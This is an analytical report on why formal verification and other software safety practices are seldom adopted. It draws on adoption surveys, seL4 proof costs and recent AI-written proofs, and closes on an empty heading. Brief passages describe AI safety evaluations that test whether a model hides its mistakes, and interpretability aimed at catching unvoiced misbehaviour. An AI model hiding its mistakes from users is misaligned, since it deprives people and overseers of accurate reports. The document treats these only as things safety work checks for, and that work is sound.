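# Why well-documented software safety practices go unadopted and what that predicts for AI developers

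## The practices and what it means to adopt them

Software safety practices are methods for keeping software from causing harm, or for showing in advance that it is unlikely to. Engineers have worked on them for about half a century, mostly for aircraft, power stations, weapons and other systems whose failure can kill people. Although government agencies have published manuals for them and companies have reported good results, most software companies do not use most of them. In 1997, Knight and colleagues asked why engineers did not use mathematical methods more widely. More than twenty years later, in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2020), Gleirscher and Marmsoler thought the question was still justified.

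The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have safety practices too, some borrowed from older industries and some new. If the reasons software companies didn't use known methods also apply to AI companies, the software record should help predict which practices they will adopt. That comparison requires defining the practices and what counts as adopting one.

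### The software practices

Formal methods are techniques for describing a system in mathematics and reasoning about whether it has stated properties. NASA's *Formal Methods Specification and Verification Guidebook for Software and Computer Systems* (1995) describes methods of varying strictness, from a little mathematical notation in an English document to proofs that a computer checks. Formal verification is at the strict end. It means proving, usually with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must and must not do.

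The NASA guidebook has a small example about a tank of cooling water. The tank holds at most 10 units, and 1 unit drains away between one reading and the next. When the level is down to 1 or less, a sensor comes on and the system adds 9 units. Slightly simplified, the specification takes three lines:

```
A level is a whole number from 0 to 10.
fill(L) = L + 9 if L is 1 or less; otherwise fill(L) = L.
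For every level L:  0 ≤ fill(L) − 1 ≤ 10.
```

The property to prove, on the third line, is that the tank has neither overflowed nor run short after any refill and one unit of use. If L is 0 or 1, the refill brings the tank to 9 or 10, and the next reading is 8 or 9. If L is anything from 2 to 10, the system adds nothing, and the next reading is between 1 and 9. These two cases cover every possible level, so the proof rules out an overflow from any starting level. With only eleven levels, a tester could have tried them all. Real programs have far too many states to test each one, but a proof can still cover them all.

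NASA's example also contains a deliberate mistake. The first draft gives the next level as L + fill(L) − 1, which counts the water already in the tank twice. At level 9 the formula gives a next level of 17 units, but the tank holds only 10. Someone who spot-checked it at levels 0 to 5 would have seen only numbers within range. Trying to prove the third line for every level exposes the error.

The proof doesn't establish that the three lines describe the real tank. If the sensor sticks, or the pump delivers 12 units, the tank overflows even though the proof is correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point about proofs that AI systems write in *The proof is in the spec*, where they explain that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) criticizes people's use of "formally verified" for quite different things. Systems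 that carry the label can still have bugs.

Many engineers use a lighter formal method called model checking. They describe a design and the rules it must follow, and a program searches the states the design can reach for one that breaks a rule. This tests the design before anyone has written the code, but it does not show that the code follows the design.

Static analysis means automatically checking program code for faults without running it. An analyser might flag a path on which the program would divide by zero or use memory it has already freed. The engineer usually does not have to write a specification first, because these are faults in almost any program. Static analysis and formal methods overlap. Gleirscher and Marmsoler count abstract interpretation, which some static analysers use, as a formal method.

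A safety standard is a published document listing the steps and evidence expected of those who build safety-critical systems. Aviation's standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Some standards prescribe particular steps, while others set a goal and let the developer decide how to meet it. Britain's main military safety standard sets goals, and developers must show how they achieved safety and support their claims with evidence. The conference paper *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* says that one of the subtlest questions in such work is when the evidence is enough.

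Developers make that demonstration in a document called a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) quotes the standard's definition, which is essentially a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy and transport, where safety had long meant obeying design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a developer could obey every rule without examining whether the whole system was safe. A developer writing a safety case therefore has to argue that the system is safe, rather than list completed steps. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

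All of this work belongs to assurance, the business of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its use.

### The AI practices

A large language model learns its behaviour from data, and no programmer has written down what it should do in each situation, so the tank method is hard to apply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that developers still struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for models to show it reliably. AI companies rely mainly on three other practices.

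The most familiar practice is the evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, run to inform decisions about risk. Testers might check whether a model can guide a novice through the harder steps of making a pathogen, or whether it hides its mistakes from its user. In a good evaluation, testers try to draw out everything the model can do, since a half-hearted attempt would make it look safer than it is.

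Safety cases for AI follow the older pattern. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an imaginary model. The scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is incapable of such harm because its capabilities stay below set limits. The evidence includes evaluation results, outside testers' reports and expert advice on where the limits belong. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that an argument of this form would be sound.

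Interpretability methods examine a neural network's internal activity to work out what it computes. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift towards nearer-term uses, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding its cause afterwards.

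A safety framework is a company's overarching published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 12 companies had one by November 2025. Unlike a safety case, which covers one system in one setting, a framework applies to all of a company's most advanced systems. It is a statement of intent, so publishing one is not the same as adopting the practices it describes.

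### Well-documented does not mean proven

A practice is well-documented if usable guidance on it has been published and somebody has reported success with it. Formal methods met that standard long ago. NASA's 1995 guidebook for managers covered how to staff, train for and plan a first project, and a second volume, the *Formal Methods Specification and Analysis Guidebook*, covered the techniques for practitioners.

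Some of the best-known success stories come from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe how engineers modelled a risky change to the storage service S3 and removed several design bugs early. Modelling also let a database team cut the network round trips needed to commit a transaction from 2 to 1.5. These are a company's accounts of its own work, and none compares similar projects with and without the method. Gleirscher and Marmsoler describe the evidence for the usefulness of formal methods in general as scarce and largely anecdotal. Some companies that ignore a published method may therefore be ignoring one that hasn't been proven to work.

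### Four grades of adoption

"Adopted" can describe anything from a summer pilot to a rule that blocks a product launch. Four grades separate the main possibilities:

1. Tried once: a team has run the practice on a single project, often as a pilot.
2. Used on some projects: several teams use it, when somebody chooses to.
3. Routine use: teams apply it to every relevant project by default.
4. Binding use: its result can stop, delay or change a release.

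The first grade can be a sensible place to begin. NASA advised newcomers to run a small trial before committing a whole project. But an organisation can stay at a low grade for a long time, even after a success.

AWS's use of TLA+ is a good example. TLA+ is a specification language, developed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, that lets engineers describe a design in mathematics and check it. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reported that AWS engineers had used formal specification and model checking on critical systems since 2011. According to the paper, seven teams had used TLA+ by 2014, and all had found it highly valuable. Executives were encouraging more teams to write specifications, and managers were setting aside engineers' time for it. A reader in 2014 could reasonably have expected routine use within a few years.

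Nine years later, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), in *TLA+ at AWS*, found more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code but still called the use of TLA+ "grassroots and ad hoc". In their account, an engineer with a hard problem hears about TLA+, learns it in less than a week, models the design, fixes it and moves on. This pattern is the second grade of adoption. The count of 100 may also overstate current use, since a model can stay in a repository long after everyone has stopped using it.

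Cedar, another AWS project, shows binding use. It is a language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. Its developers keep a mathematical model of Cedar, prove properties of the model, and feed random inputs to both the model and the working code to check that the answers agree. The presentation *Lean*, about the proof tool of that name, reports roughly 100 million of these tests a night. According to AWS's open-source blog, the developers do not release a new version unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date. Cedar's design documents already described proofs as a requirement for release when the team still used a different proof language.

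The grade applies to a particular practice in a particular place, so the question of whether AWS has adopted formal methods has no single answer. A company can hold the top grade for one product while its use of another method still depends on personal enthusiasm.

The AI companies show a similar split. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues take this from the companies' own reports. If those reports are right, evaluation results changed releases, which is binding use. Safety cases reached the second grade at best. Several leading developers mentioned them in their frameworks, and some used them, or something equivalent, to justify safeguards, but Bengio and colleagues describe adoption as limited and inconsistent.

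Adoption figures depend on the question engineers are asked. If they are asked whether they have ever used a formal method, those who only tried one in an abandoned pilot will also say yes. Far fewer will say yes if asked whether a failed proof would delay their next release. Both results could be reported as adoption.

### Three reasons for not adopting

Suppose a practice would cost a company C, including training, tools and delay. It would save the company B in expected losses and save others, such as customers and bystanders, a further E. If the company does not adopt the practice, one of three things is true, leaving aside exact ties.

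The practice may cost more than its total benefit (B + E is less than C), in which case a company is right to skip it. A proof that costs $1 million and prevents $200,000 of expected harm is a waste, whoever would have suffered the harm. Brooker and Desai take roughly this view of full proof. They judge it worth the large investment for critical security boundaries, such as the one between a cloud customer's programs and the machine they share with others, but AWS relies on cheaper methods for much of its other code. NASA likewise warned that formal methods suit some applications poorly, including heavy numerical computation, and that an organisation without an orderly development process has more basic things to fix first.

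Or the practice may be worth its cost to society but not to the company, because B is less than C but B + E is greater. Say the same $1 million proof would prevent $3 million of expected harm, of which only $400,000 would fall on the company. Society would gain a net $2 million, but the company would lose $600,000. Better training or easier-to-use tools will not make the proof worthwhile for the company unless they make it much cheaper. Otherwise, something has to shift the loss onto the company or require the practice.

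The remaining possibility is that the practice would benefit the company more than it costs (B > C), but something blocks it. Managers may not know that the method exists, or may not be able to find anyone who can use it. Often the costs and benefits fall on different people inside the company. An engineer with a deadline has to spend all the time it takes to learn a difficult method on the first project, while the company would recover that time over the next ten. Brooker and Desai name the steep learning curve and the need for specialised expertise as the main barriers, and add that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning.

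Only the second and third cases are failures, but all three look alike from outside because the company does not use the method. One way to tell them apart is to see whether adoption rises when a single obstacle is removed. Many AWS engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks like mathematics, so from 2019 the company developed P, a language in which a design looks more like the systems they already build. Teams behind several flagship products, including S3, now use it. This suggests that difficulty had been blocking a worthwhile practice, but the evidence is not conclusive because Brooker and Desai do not say how many teams tried P and dropped it.

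The answer can also change over time, because C can change. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Where proof once took too much work to be worthwhile, skipping it may have been right at the time but may no longer be.

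## What surveys of software engineers say stops them

It is hard to tell from outside why a company has skipped a practice, so researchers have been asking engineers since about 1992, nearly always about formal methods. The answers are fairly consistent, and engineers mostly blame poor tools and a shortage of skills. But most respondents were researchers, tool developers or willing users, so their answers are better evidence of what makes formal methods hard to use than of why most companies never try them.

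### Open questions, 1992 to 2013

Stephen Austin and Graeme Parkin carried out one of the earliest surveys to find out why industry made so little use of formal methods. They did it for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which published it in 1993. According to Gleirscher and Marmsoler, they approached 444 people and evaluated 111 replies, mostly from British users of Z and VDM, two notations for writing specifications. The obstacles named included the notation and its mathematics, resistance to changing work practices, and a lack of suitable tools and of evidence that the benefits exceeded the costs. Scalability, meaning whether a method still works on large systems, did not come up.

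Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, in *Formal Methods*, collected data on 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods. Between November 2007 and December 2008, people who had worked on 56 of the projects filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers took the other six from published accounts. They asked what effect the methods had had:

| | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
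| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

The cost figures are questionable. An earlier draft, *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009), covered 54 projects and reported lower costs in 4% of them, or about two, and higher costs in 6%. The later version reported lower costs in 37% of 62 projects, or about 23. The eight added projects can't account for all of that increase, so the answers for many of the older projects must have changed too. The quality figure was 92% in both versions, but it rests on the respondents' own judgement.

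*Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, summarised the obstacles the same respondents saw. About a quarter said the tools were not robust enough for industrial work. Others mentioned the high cost of a first project and a lack of skills. Some blamed developers' temperament, and one wrote that many developers are "'builders' who do not want to specify everything".

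A few years later the US Air Force paid for a study of the aerospace industry, *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013). It was based on interviews with 31 people at nine organisations, including NASA, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration. Eleven of the 31 worked at Rockwell Collins, Davis's own employer. An open question about barriers produced 120 comments, which the researchers sorted into nine groups. Education had the most comments with 27, followed by tools with 20 and the "industrial environment" (schedules, contracts and staff changes) with 16. Engineering practice, certification and misconceptions had 11 each, scalability had 10, lack of evidence had 8 and cost had 6.

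That order depends partly on how the researchers sorted the comments. They put complaints that formal analysis takes too long under "industrial environment", although a manager might well call that a cost. They also counted comments rather than people, and 20 people made the 27 comments about education.

### Ranked lists in 2020

Gleirscher and Marmsoler asked respondents to rate a fixed list of seven obstacles, each as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough challenge. They advertised the online questionnaire in LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and newsletters between August 2017 and March 2019, and 216 people responded. Scalability ranked as the toughest, followed by skills and education. Maintainability, which includes keeping proofs valid as a system changes, ranked last.

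People with more than three years' experience of formal methods called the obstacles tough more often than those with less. But the more experience respondents had with a particular method, the more likely they were to plan to use it again.

Cost was not on the list, but several respondents wrote it in, along with poor fit with existing processes and doubts about whether the methods were practical. Gleirscher and Marmsoler concluded that these obstacles mattered but had no data to rank them.

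Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, went to the field's best-known figures. They invited 170 and heard from 130, among them three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize. One question offered 18 possible limits on wider use in industry, including "other", and let each expert tick up to 12. The most popular answers were:

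- Engineers lack proper training in formal methods (71.5%).
- Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance (66.9%).
- The methods do not fit properly into the industrial design process (66.9%).
- They have a steep learning curve (63.8%).
- Developers are reluctant to change how they work (62.3%).

Only 26.9% of respondents chose the option that formal methods cost too much and bring no perceived immediate value. Fewer still, 13.1%, agreed that other approaches to software quality do better, but people who have built careers on a method are unlikely to say that others work better.

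Later writers have treated this ranking as established. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) repeats its first four answers as the top barriers to adoption. In their own search for tools, its engineers also complained of patchy documentation and of terminology that differs from one tool to the next.

### Longer interviews in 2025

*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) covers deductive verification, which is formal verification of the code itself. Engineers either build a proof step by step or add notes to the code that let a tool find one. The researchers approached 56 people and interviewed 30 for about an hour each, but left out one interview because the person turned out to have no experience of the method.

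Of the remaining 29 interviewees, 19 said the work takes a lot of expertise. Sixteen mentioned slow tools, 15 had trouble communicating with people outside the field, and 13 found the tools immature. Twelve described a steep learning curve, and 12 talked about proof maintenance, or repairing proofs when the code changes. Ten brought up cost relative to benefit when discussing barriers.

The most common answer, given by 22 interviewees, was that whether to verify software should depend on how critical it is. This is a reason to leave some software unverified rather than an obstacle to verifying it. On that view, most companies are right not to prove most of their code, and one interviewee said roughly that. The view implies that proving such code would cost more than it is worth.

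For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025) spoke to seven engineers whose companies, including ASML and Philips, already use a tool called Dezyne. Engineers describe a component's behaviour in Dezyne's own language, and the tool checks the description and generates working code from it. The seven reported big changes to how they design software but only minor ones to development and operation. Four of them said the approach scaled well. When a component was too complex to check, they split it up. But all seven found the language difficult, especially to learn.

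Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025), in *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, relied less on invited experts. They analysed 1,420 questions on the help site Stack Overflow about languages with built-in verification, then surveyed 31 practitioners. The main obstacles were again steep learning curves and poor usability. The questions are useful evidence because programmers wrote them to get work done, not to help a researcher, but people only post about a language once they have started using it.

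### What has stayed the same

Respondents in different countries, asked in different ways, have cited skills and tools as obstacles throughout these thirty years. Some complaints have hardly changed. Some users in 1992 struggled with mathematical notation, and AWS engineers later had the same trouble with TLA+.

Engineers have complained about tools for thirty years, even though the tools seem to have improved. Gleirscher and Marmsoler think the field has done a good deal about the lack of tools in 1992, but much less about difficult notation or resistance to new processes. Model checking, which depends on automatic tools, rose from 13% of the 1990s projects in Woodcock and colleagues' survey to 51% of those from the following decade. Expectations seem to have risen too. One respondent to that survey wanted answers "in seconds or minutes rather than days", and an interviewee in 2025 told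 Brugger and colleagues that waiting more than ten seconds was annoying. The complaints therefore don't show that one more round of improvement to the tools would persuade everyone else to adopt them.

### Where the studies disagree

The studies agree much less about which obstacle matters most:

| Study | Most cited or toughest | Scalability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Education | 10 of 120 comments | 6 of 120 comments |
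| Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Scalability | Toughest of seven | Not on the list |
| Garavel and colleagues | Lack of training | Not on the list | 26.9% of experts |
| Brugger and colleagues | Expertise | Slow tools: 16 of 29 people | 10 of 29 people |

The two surveys from 2020 probably disagree less than their rankings suggest, because some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. Garavel and colleagues did not offer scalability as a possible limit on adoption, so it could not appear in that ranking. When they asked the same experts what researchers should work on most urgently, 70% chose scalability, more than chose any other answer.

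The studies also conflict on proof maintenance, which ranked as the least worrying challenge in 2020 and as one of five main barriers in 2025. The most likely explanation is that the two groups used different methods. Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed users of all kinds of formal methods, many of them highly automated. After a design change, an engineer using a model checker can update the model and run the checker again, but one who guided a proof by hand may have to rework it. In the 2020 data, respondents who used theorem proving were among those most likely to call maintainability tough, while users of model checking seldom did. Brugger and colleagues interviewed only people who do deductive verification, who are more likely to face this problem.

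If that is right, maintenance matters little to a team checking a design but a great deal to a team proving code that changes every week. A single ranking for "formal methods" hides this difference. Brugger and colleagues report that interviewees preferred to verify code that had stopped changing, a preference that excludes much commercial software.

Few of the 2020 experts called formal methods too costly, but only 15.4% thought they paid off immediately. Another 58.5% expected them to pay off in the medium and long term. A manager with a budget for this year could accept both figures and still decline to adopt them. Other obstacles named in these surveys also involve cost, since companies have to pay for training and for the time engineers need to climb a steep learning curve. When 71.5% of experts blame poor training and 26.9% blame cost, some of the first group may be describing an expense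 that employers have declined to meet.

### Who answered

Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that they may have reached up to 20,000 people, which puts their response rate at 1 to 2%. With a rate that low, small differences in willingness to reply can greatly change the makeup of a sample. If 2,000 of the 20,000 were enthusiasts and 5% of them replied, compared with 0.5% of everyone else, enthusiasts would be a tenth of the population but supply 100 of the 190 replies. Something like this may have happened, since the strongest motive respondents gave for using formal methods was private interest. Gleirscher and Marmsoler acknowledge a bias towards experts.

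Garavel and colleagues got responses from 76% of the people they invited, but they had handpicked those people. Their survey is a good guide to what leading specialists believed in 2020. It can't show whether those specialists were right about companies most of them had never worked for.

Many respondents also had a professional stake in the answer. Of the 30 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 17 helped develop tools they used, 21 worked in universities or the public sector, and 14 were students, mostly doctoral. The researchers note that such people may overrate formal methods, but also that 27 of the 30 interviews covered projects at companies or with industrial partners, so the experience was not purely academic. I would add only that people who teach formal methods and build tools for them may be inclined to conclude that industry needs more teaching and better tools.

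People who tried a method and gave up hardly appear in the project collection from 2009. In the earlier draft, 94% of respondents agreed that using formal methods had been a success on their project, and nobody disagreed. Verum, which makes Dezyne, chose the interview candidates for the Dezyne study and employs one of the study's authors. Chiari and colleagues admit that this selection may have excluded less enthusiastic users, and they ask readers to treat comparisons based on seven people as purely indicative.

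Leaving these people out could change the ranking. If 60 of 100 teams drop a method because the tool is too slow, and the other 40 carry on but wish they had more trained staff, a survey of current users would find that training was the main barrier. There is a hint of this in the 2020 data, where skills ranked above tools among all respondents, but users who planned to cut back on formal methods put tool deficiencies first.

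### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

Even a perfect sample would only show what engineers believe is stopping them. At almost any company that does not use formal methods, engineers lack training in them, whatever the company's reason for not using them. The company in the earlier example would lose $600,000 on a proof, so it has no reason to hire or train anyone to write one, but its engineers could still truthfully report a lack of training.

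The lack of training may itself result from low adoption. If few employers ask for a skill, few students will learn it, and universities will have less reason to teach it. Garavel and colleagues observed that formal methods courses were shrinking at many universities, probably because the universities considered them too difficult. The resulting shortage of trained engineers then makes adoption harder for the next company. Surveys taken at a single moment cannot show how much the lack of training causes low adoption and how much it results from it.

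One detail in the aerospace study comes closer to identifying a cause. Five interviewees complained that tools were not user-friendly, and three of them named no other barrier. Better tools might have led those three to use formal methods, but that is a small sample, and they were predicting their own behaviour. AWS's experience with P is more informative because it shows what teams actually did.

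The questionnaires also rarely asked about incentives, so incentives may matter more than their place in these rankings suggests. All seven obstacles on Gleirscher and Marmsoler's list concern the methods, the tools or the people using them, and none concerns who bears the losses when software fails. The closest option in the expert survey was that many companies give too little attention to software quality and security, and 56.2% chose it. One expert commented elsewhere in the survey that "companies get away with the consequences of their bad development".

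### The people who never considered it

Most software engineers have never had to decide whether to use a formal method, and these studies include almost none of them, partly by design. Woodcock and colleagues started from projects that had used formal methods. Brugger and colleagues invited people for their experience, and Chiari and colleagues required at least six months with Dezyne. These choices were sensible for studying users' experiences, because someone who has never used a proof tool cannot say whether it is slow.

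The aerospace researchers did look for less experienced people, and nine of their 31 interviewees were novices. According to the project's poster, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, some interviewees knew of formal methods without having used them. But the researchers had chosen organisations and individuals for their known interest or experience in formal methods, so even the novices were unusual.

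Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey was open to people who had never used formal methods, and let them answer "I don't know" where they had no experience. But only 36 of the 216 respondents had never applied formal methods in any field, and only ten of those also had no plans to. Those ten are the respondents most like the engineers whose behaviour most needs explaining. An engineer with no interest in the subject is unlikely to belong to the mailing lists where the survey appeared, or to spend a quarter of an hour on it after seeing the title.

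Limited evidence suggests that outsiders see different obstacles than practitioners do. In the aerospace study, novices made 10 of the 27 comments about education. They worried less than other interviewees about tools and more about misconceptions. In the 2020 survey, people who had never used formal methods in practice saw skills as a bigger problem than practitioners did, while practitioners were more concerned about scalability. Many of the non-practitioners were students, which may explain part of that gap. Still, it makes sense that people meet the obstacles in order, because they have to learn a method before they can have trouble with its tools, and finish a proof before they can struggle to maintain it.

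Someone who never considered a method never reached these obstacles. They may not have heard of it, no customer may have asked for it, or they may have correctly judged that their product did not need it. To find out which, researchers would have to pick software projects at random, whatever methods they use, and ask each team how it decided what checking to do.

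## The cost of proof and the shortage of people who can do it

A team that never considered formal verification may have been right to ignore it. A company gains from a practice only if its expected saving (B) exceeds the cost (C). That saving is the product of three things, so the condition becomes

```
p × L × s > C
```

Here p is the probability that the product fails seriously during its life, L is what that failure would cost the company, and s is the share of such failures the practice prevents.

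### A photo app and a pacemaker

Suppose two companies are each considering proving a few thousand lines of critical code correct, one in a photo app and the other in a pacemaker. Each proof would cost $3 million, which is close to the cost of a real one. The other figures are invented, and the odds are the same for both products so that only the loss differs.

| | Photo app | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
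| Chance of a serious failure (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Company's loss from it (L) | $500,000 | $200 million |
| Share of failures prevented (s) | 60% | 60% |
| Expected saving (p × L × s) | $15,000 | $6 million |
| Cost of the proof (C) | $3 million | $3 million |

The pacemaker company comes out $3 million ahead, while the photo company would spend $3 million to save $15,000. At these odds, a proof is worth its cost only if one failure would cost the company more than $100 million. If an app loses people's holiday pictures, its maker gives some refunds and gets bad reviews. A faulty pacemaker can lead to a recall, surgery to replace the devices and lawsuits. L includes only the harm that the company ends up paying for.

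The case for proving the pacemaker's code correct is less certain than it looks. If the chance of failure is 2% rather than 5%, the saving drops to $2.4 million and the proof costs more than it saves. It is also easy to overestimate s, because proving the code correct does not prevent broken wires or flat batteries. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that engineers seldom use formal methods, even for medical devices and aircraft, because writing proofs takes PhD-level training and a lot of labour.

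### What the seL4 proof cost

The best measurements of that labour come from seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls what every other program on a machine may do, so one bug in it can expose everything else. seL4 is unusually small, at about 8,700 lines of the programming language C. In July 2009 a research team in Sydney finished proving that the code does what its specification says. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later set out where the time went:

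| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving this kernel correct | 11 |

The total of 22.7 person-years came to $362 per line of code. Proving the kernel correct, including developing the tools, took about nine times as much effort as building it. But the tools are reusable, and the team estimated that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years, including the proof, or $127 per line. That is only twice what a standard cost model predicts for writing such a kernel with no special assurance.

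Buyers who need high assurance already pay more than this. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. For seL4 that would be about $8.7 million. The team's 2009 paper gave $10,000 per line, which Klein and colleagues later corrected as a typo. Quoting the old figure overstates proof's cost advantage tenfold. The corrected comparison is still between a measured cost and a rule of thumb, and the 8 person-years are a forecast.

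Student projects and other early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the proof of that code began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144.

### Where the effort goes

Engineers have to write the specification first. *Formal Methods: From Academia to Industrial Practice* (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, 2020) cites an estimate that this can take about 30% of a project's time before coding starts, although later phases get shorter. For seL4, the specification took half a person-year out of 22.7. One likely reason is that the team was describing a program it had designed itself, whereas most companies start from informal, incomplete requirements and have to keep going back to the client. The half-year also excludes later corrections, such as the some 300 changes to the top-level specification that resulted from the first stage of the proof.

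Proof also requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example from a program that unpacks compressed files. One line takes the first byte of a block of data. Most programmers would know that the block is never empty, perhaps say so in a comment, and move on. In Lean, the programmer can instead prove it by showing that blocks of this type always have a length of one.

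That proof takes one line, but a large program relies on many such facts, and some of them, called invariants, must stay true after every operation the program can perform. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the longer of the two stages of the seL4 proof. The work can also be maddening. ImperialViolet describes spending entire days on quite simple proofs, and sometimes finding after many hours that the statement to be proved was false.

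Few people can do this work. Kleppmann estimates that a few hundred people worldwide can write proofs like seL4's, though he calls this a wild guess. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* quotes a researcher who had "rarely felt as stupid and frustrated" as when learning the proof tool Coq in 2006. The post's author, who works on verification professionally, found Lean hard to learn almost twenty years later.

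A shortage this severe limits adoption even when companies have the money. If there were 300 such experts and each kernel-sized proof took 6 person-years, they could finish 50 proofs a year working full time. Those proofs would cover about 435,000 lines of code, fewer than some single commercial products contain.

Then the program changes, and some of the proof has to be done again. Klein and colleagues recorded what this cost:

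| Change to seL4 | Time to build | Time to redo the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call combining existing ones | 1 day | About a week at most |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not given | About 1 person-year |

Adding the reply permissions affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel now created and deleted these permissions as it ran, which broke invariants that proofs elsewhere relied on. The effort needed to re-verify a change therefore depends much more on how many invariants it breaks than on its length. However, the team no longer had to fix bugs in the verified code, which is a large part of maintaining most software.

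### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now do much of this work, and the largest examples are in mathematics. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People had expected the job to take years. The proof, which Anthropic published in September, has 13 million lines of Lean and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

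In October the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which ran to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and that the project produced 43.1 million lines. The agents' work also exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that somebody had to resolve.

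Both teams had an existing human proof to follow and a theorem whose meaning mathematicians agreed on. Most software has neither. Results on real programs are smaller, but they also suggest that proof is getting much cheaper.

ImperialViolet reports asking language models to prove four properties of a table used to unpack files, for example that every step through the table leads to a valid entry. Several models succeeded in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about. The finished program was ten times slower than the standard one, but verified code need not be slow. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), AWS uses a verified program to add privacy-protecting noise to data, and for one common type of noise it runs more than twice as fast as a well-known alternative.

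In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify a much larger body of security software, including encryption and TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic. The agents met 49,280 proof obligations, and supervising them cost 20 to 40 times less than doing the work by hand, but the prover did not catch every defect. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents produced over 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human labour, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries is further evidence that agents can verify code that people wrote without proof in mind.

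seL4 itself has become a test for these systems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes one that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from the kernel's proof. This doesn't mean AI could have saved 77.6% of the 11 person-years. People had already worked out which theorems to state, including the invariants that took so much of the original effort, and the theorems the system failed on may well be the hardest.

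AI may help even more with maintenance. Tweag (2026) argues that an agent that can make repairs across many files at once helps more with proofs than with ordinary programming. So far this claim rests mostly on impressions from using the tools. The seL4 team kept its proofs up to date through years of development, and none of the AI projects has run long enough to show the same. ImperialViolet also warns that in large systems, proof effort may grow too fast even for current models.

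In the adoption condition, these advances mainly reduce C, but they may not reduce it enough for the photo app. seL4's top-level specification alone took about four person-months, or some $46,000 at the project's average labour cost. If a photo company paid that much for a specification and got the proof for free, it would still spend about three times its expected saving of $15,000.

For the pacemaker, by contrast, if the specification, review and computing cost $100,000, proof would pay for itself at any chance of failure above about 0.08%. Cheap proof should therefore spread first among programs whose failures are expensive and whose correct behaviour is easy to state. Many of the programs verified in 2026, such as those for encryption and file compression, do have requirements that are easy to state.

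In the seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, says AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry, but the remaining obstacles are largely self-inflicted. Dehnel-Wild lists painful tools, over-promising, and researchers who stay in the lab instead of supporting customers.

### The specification problem

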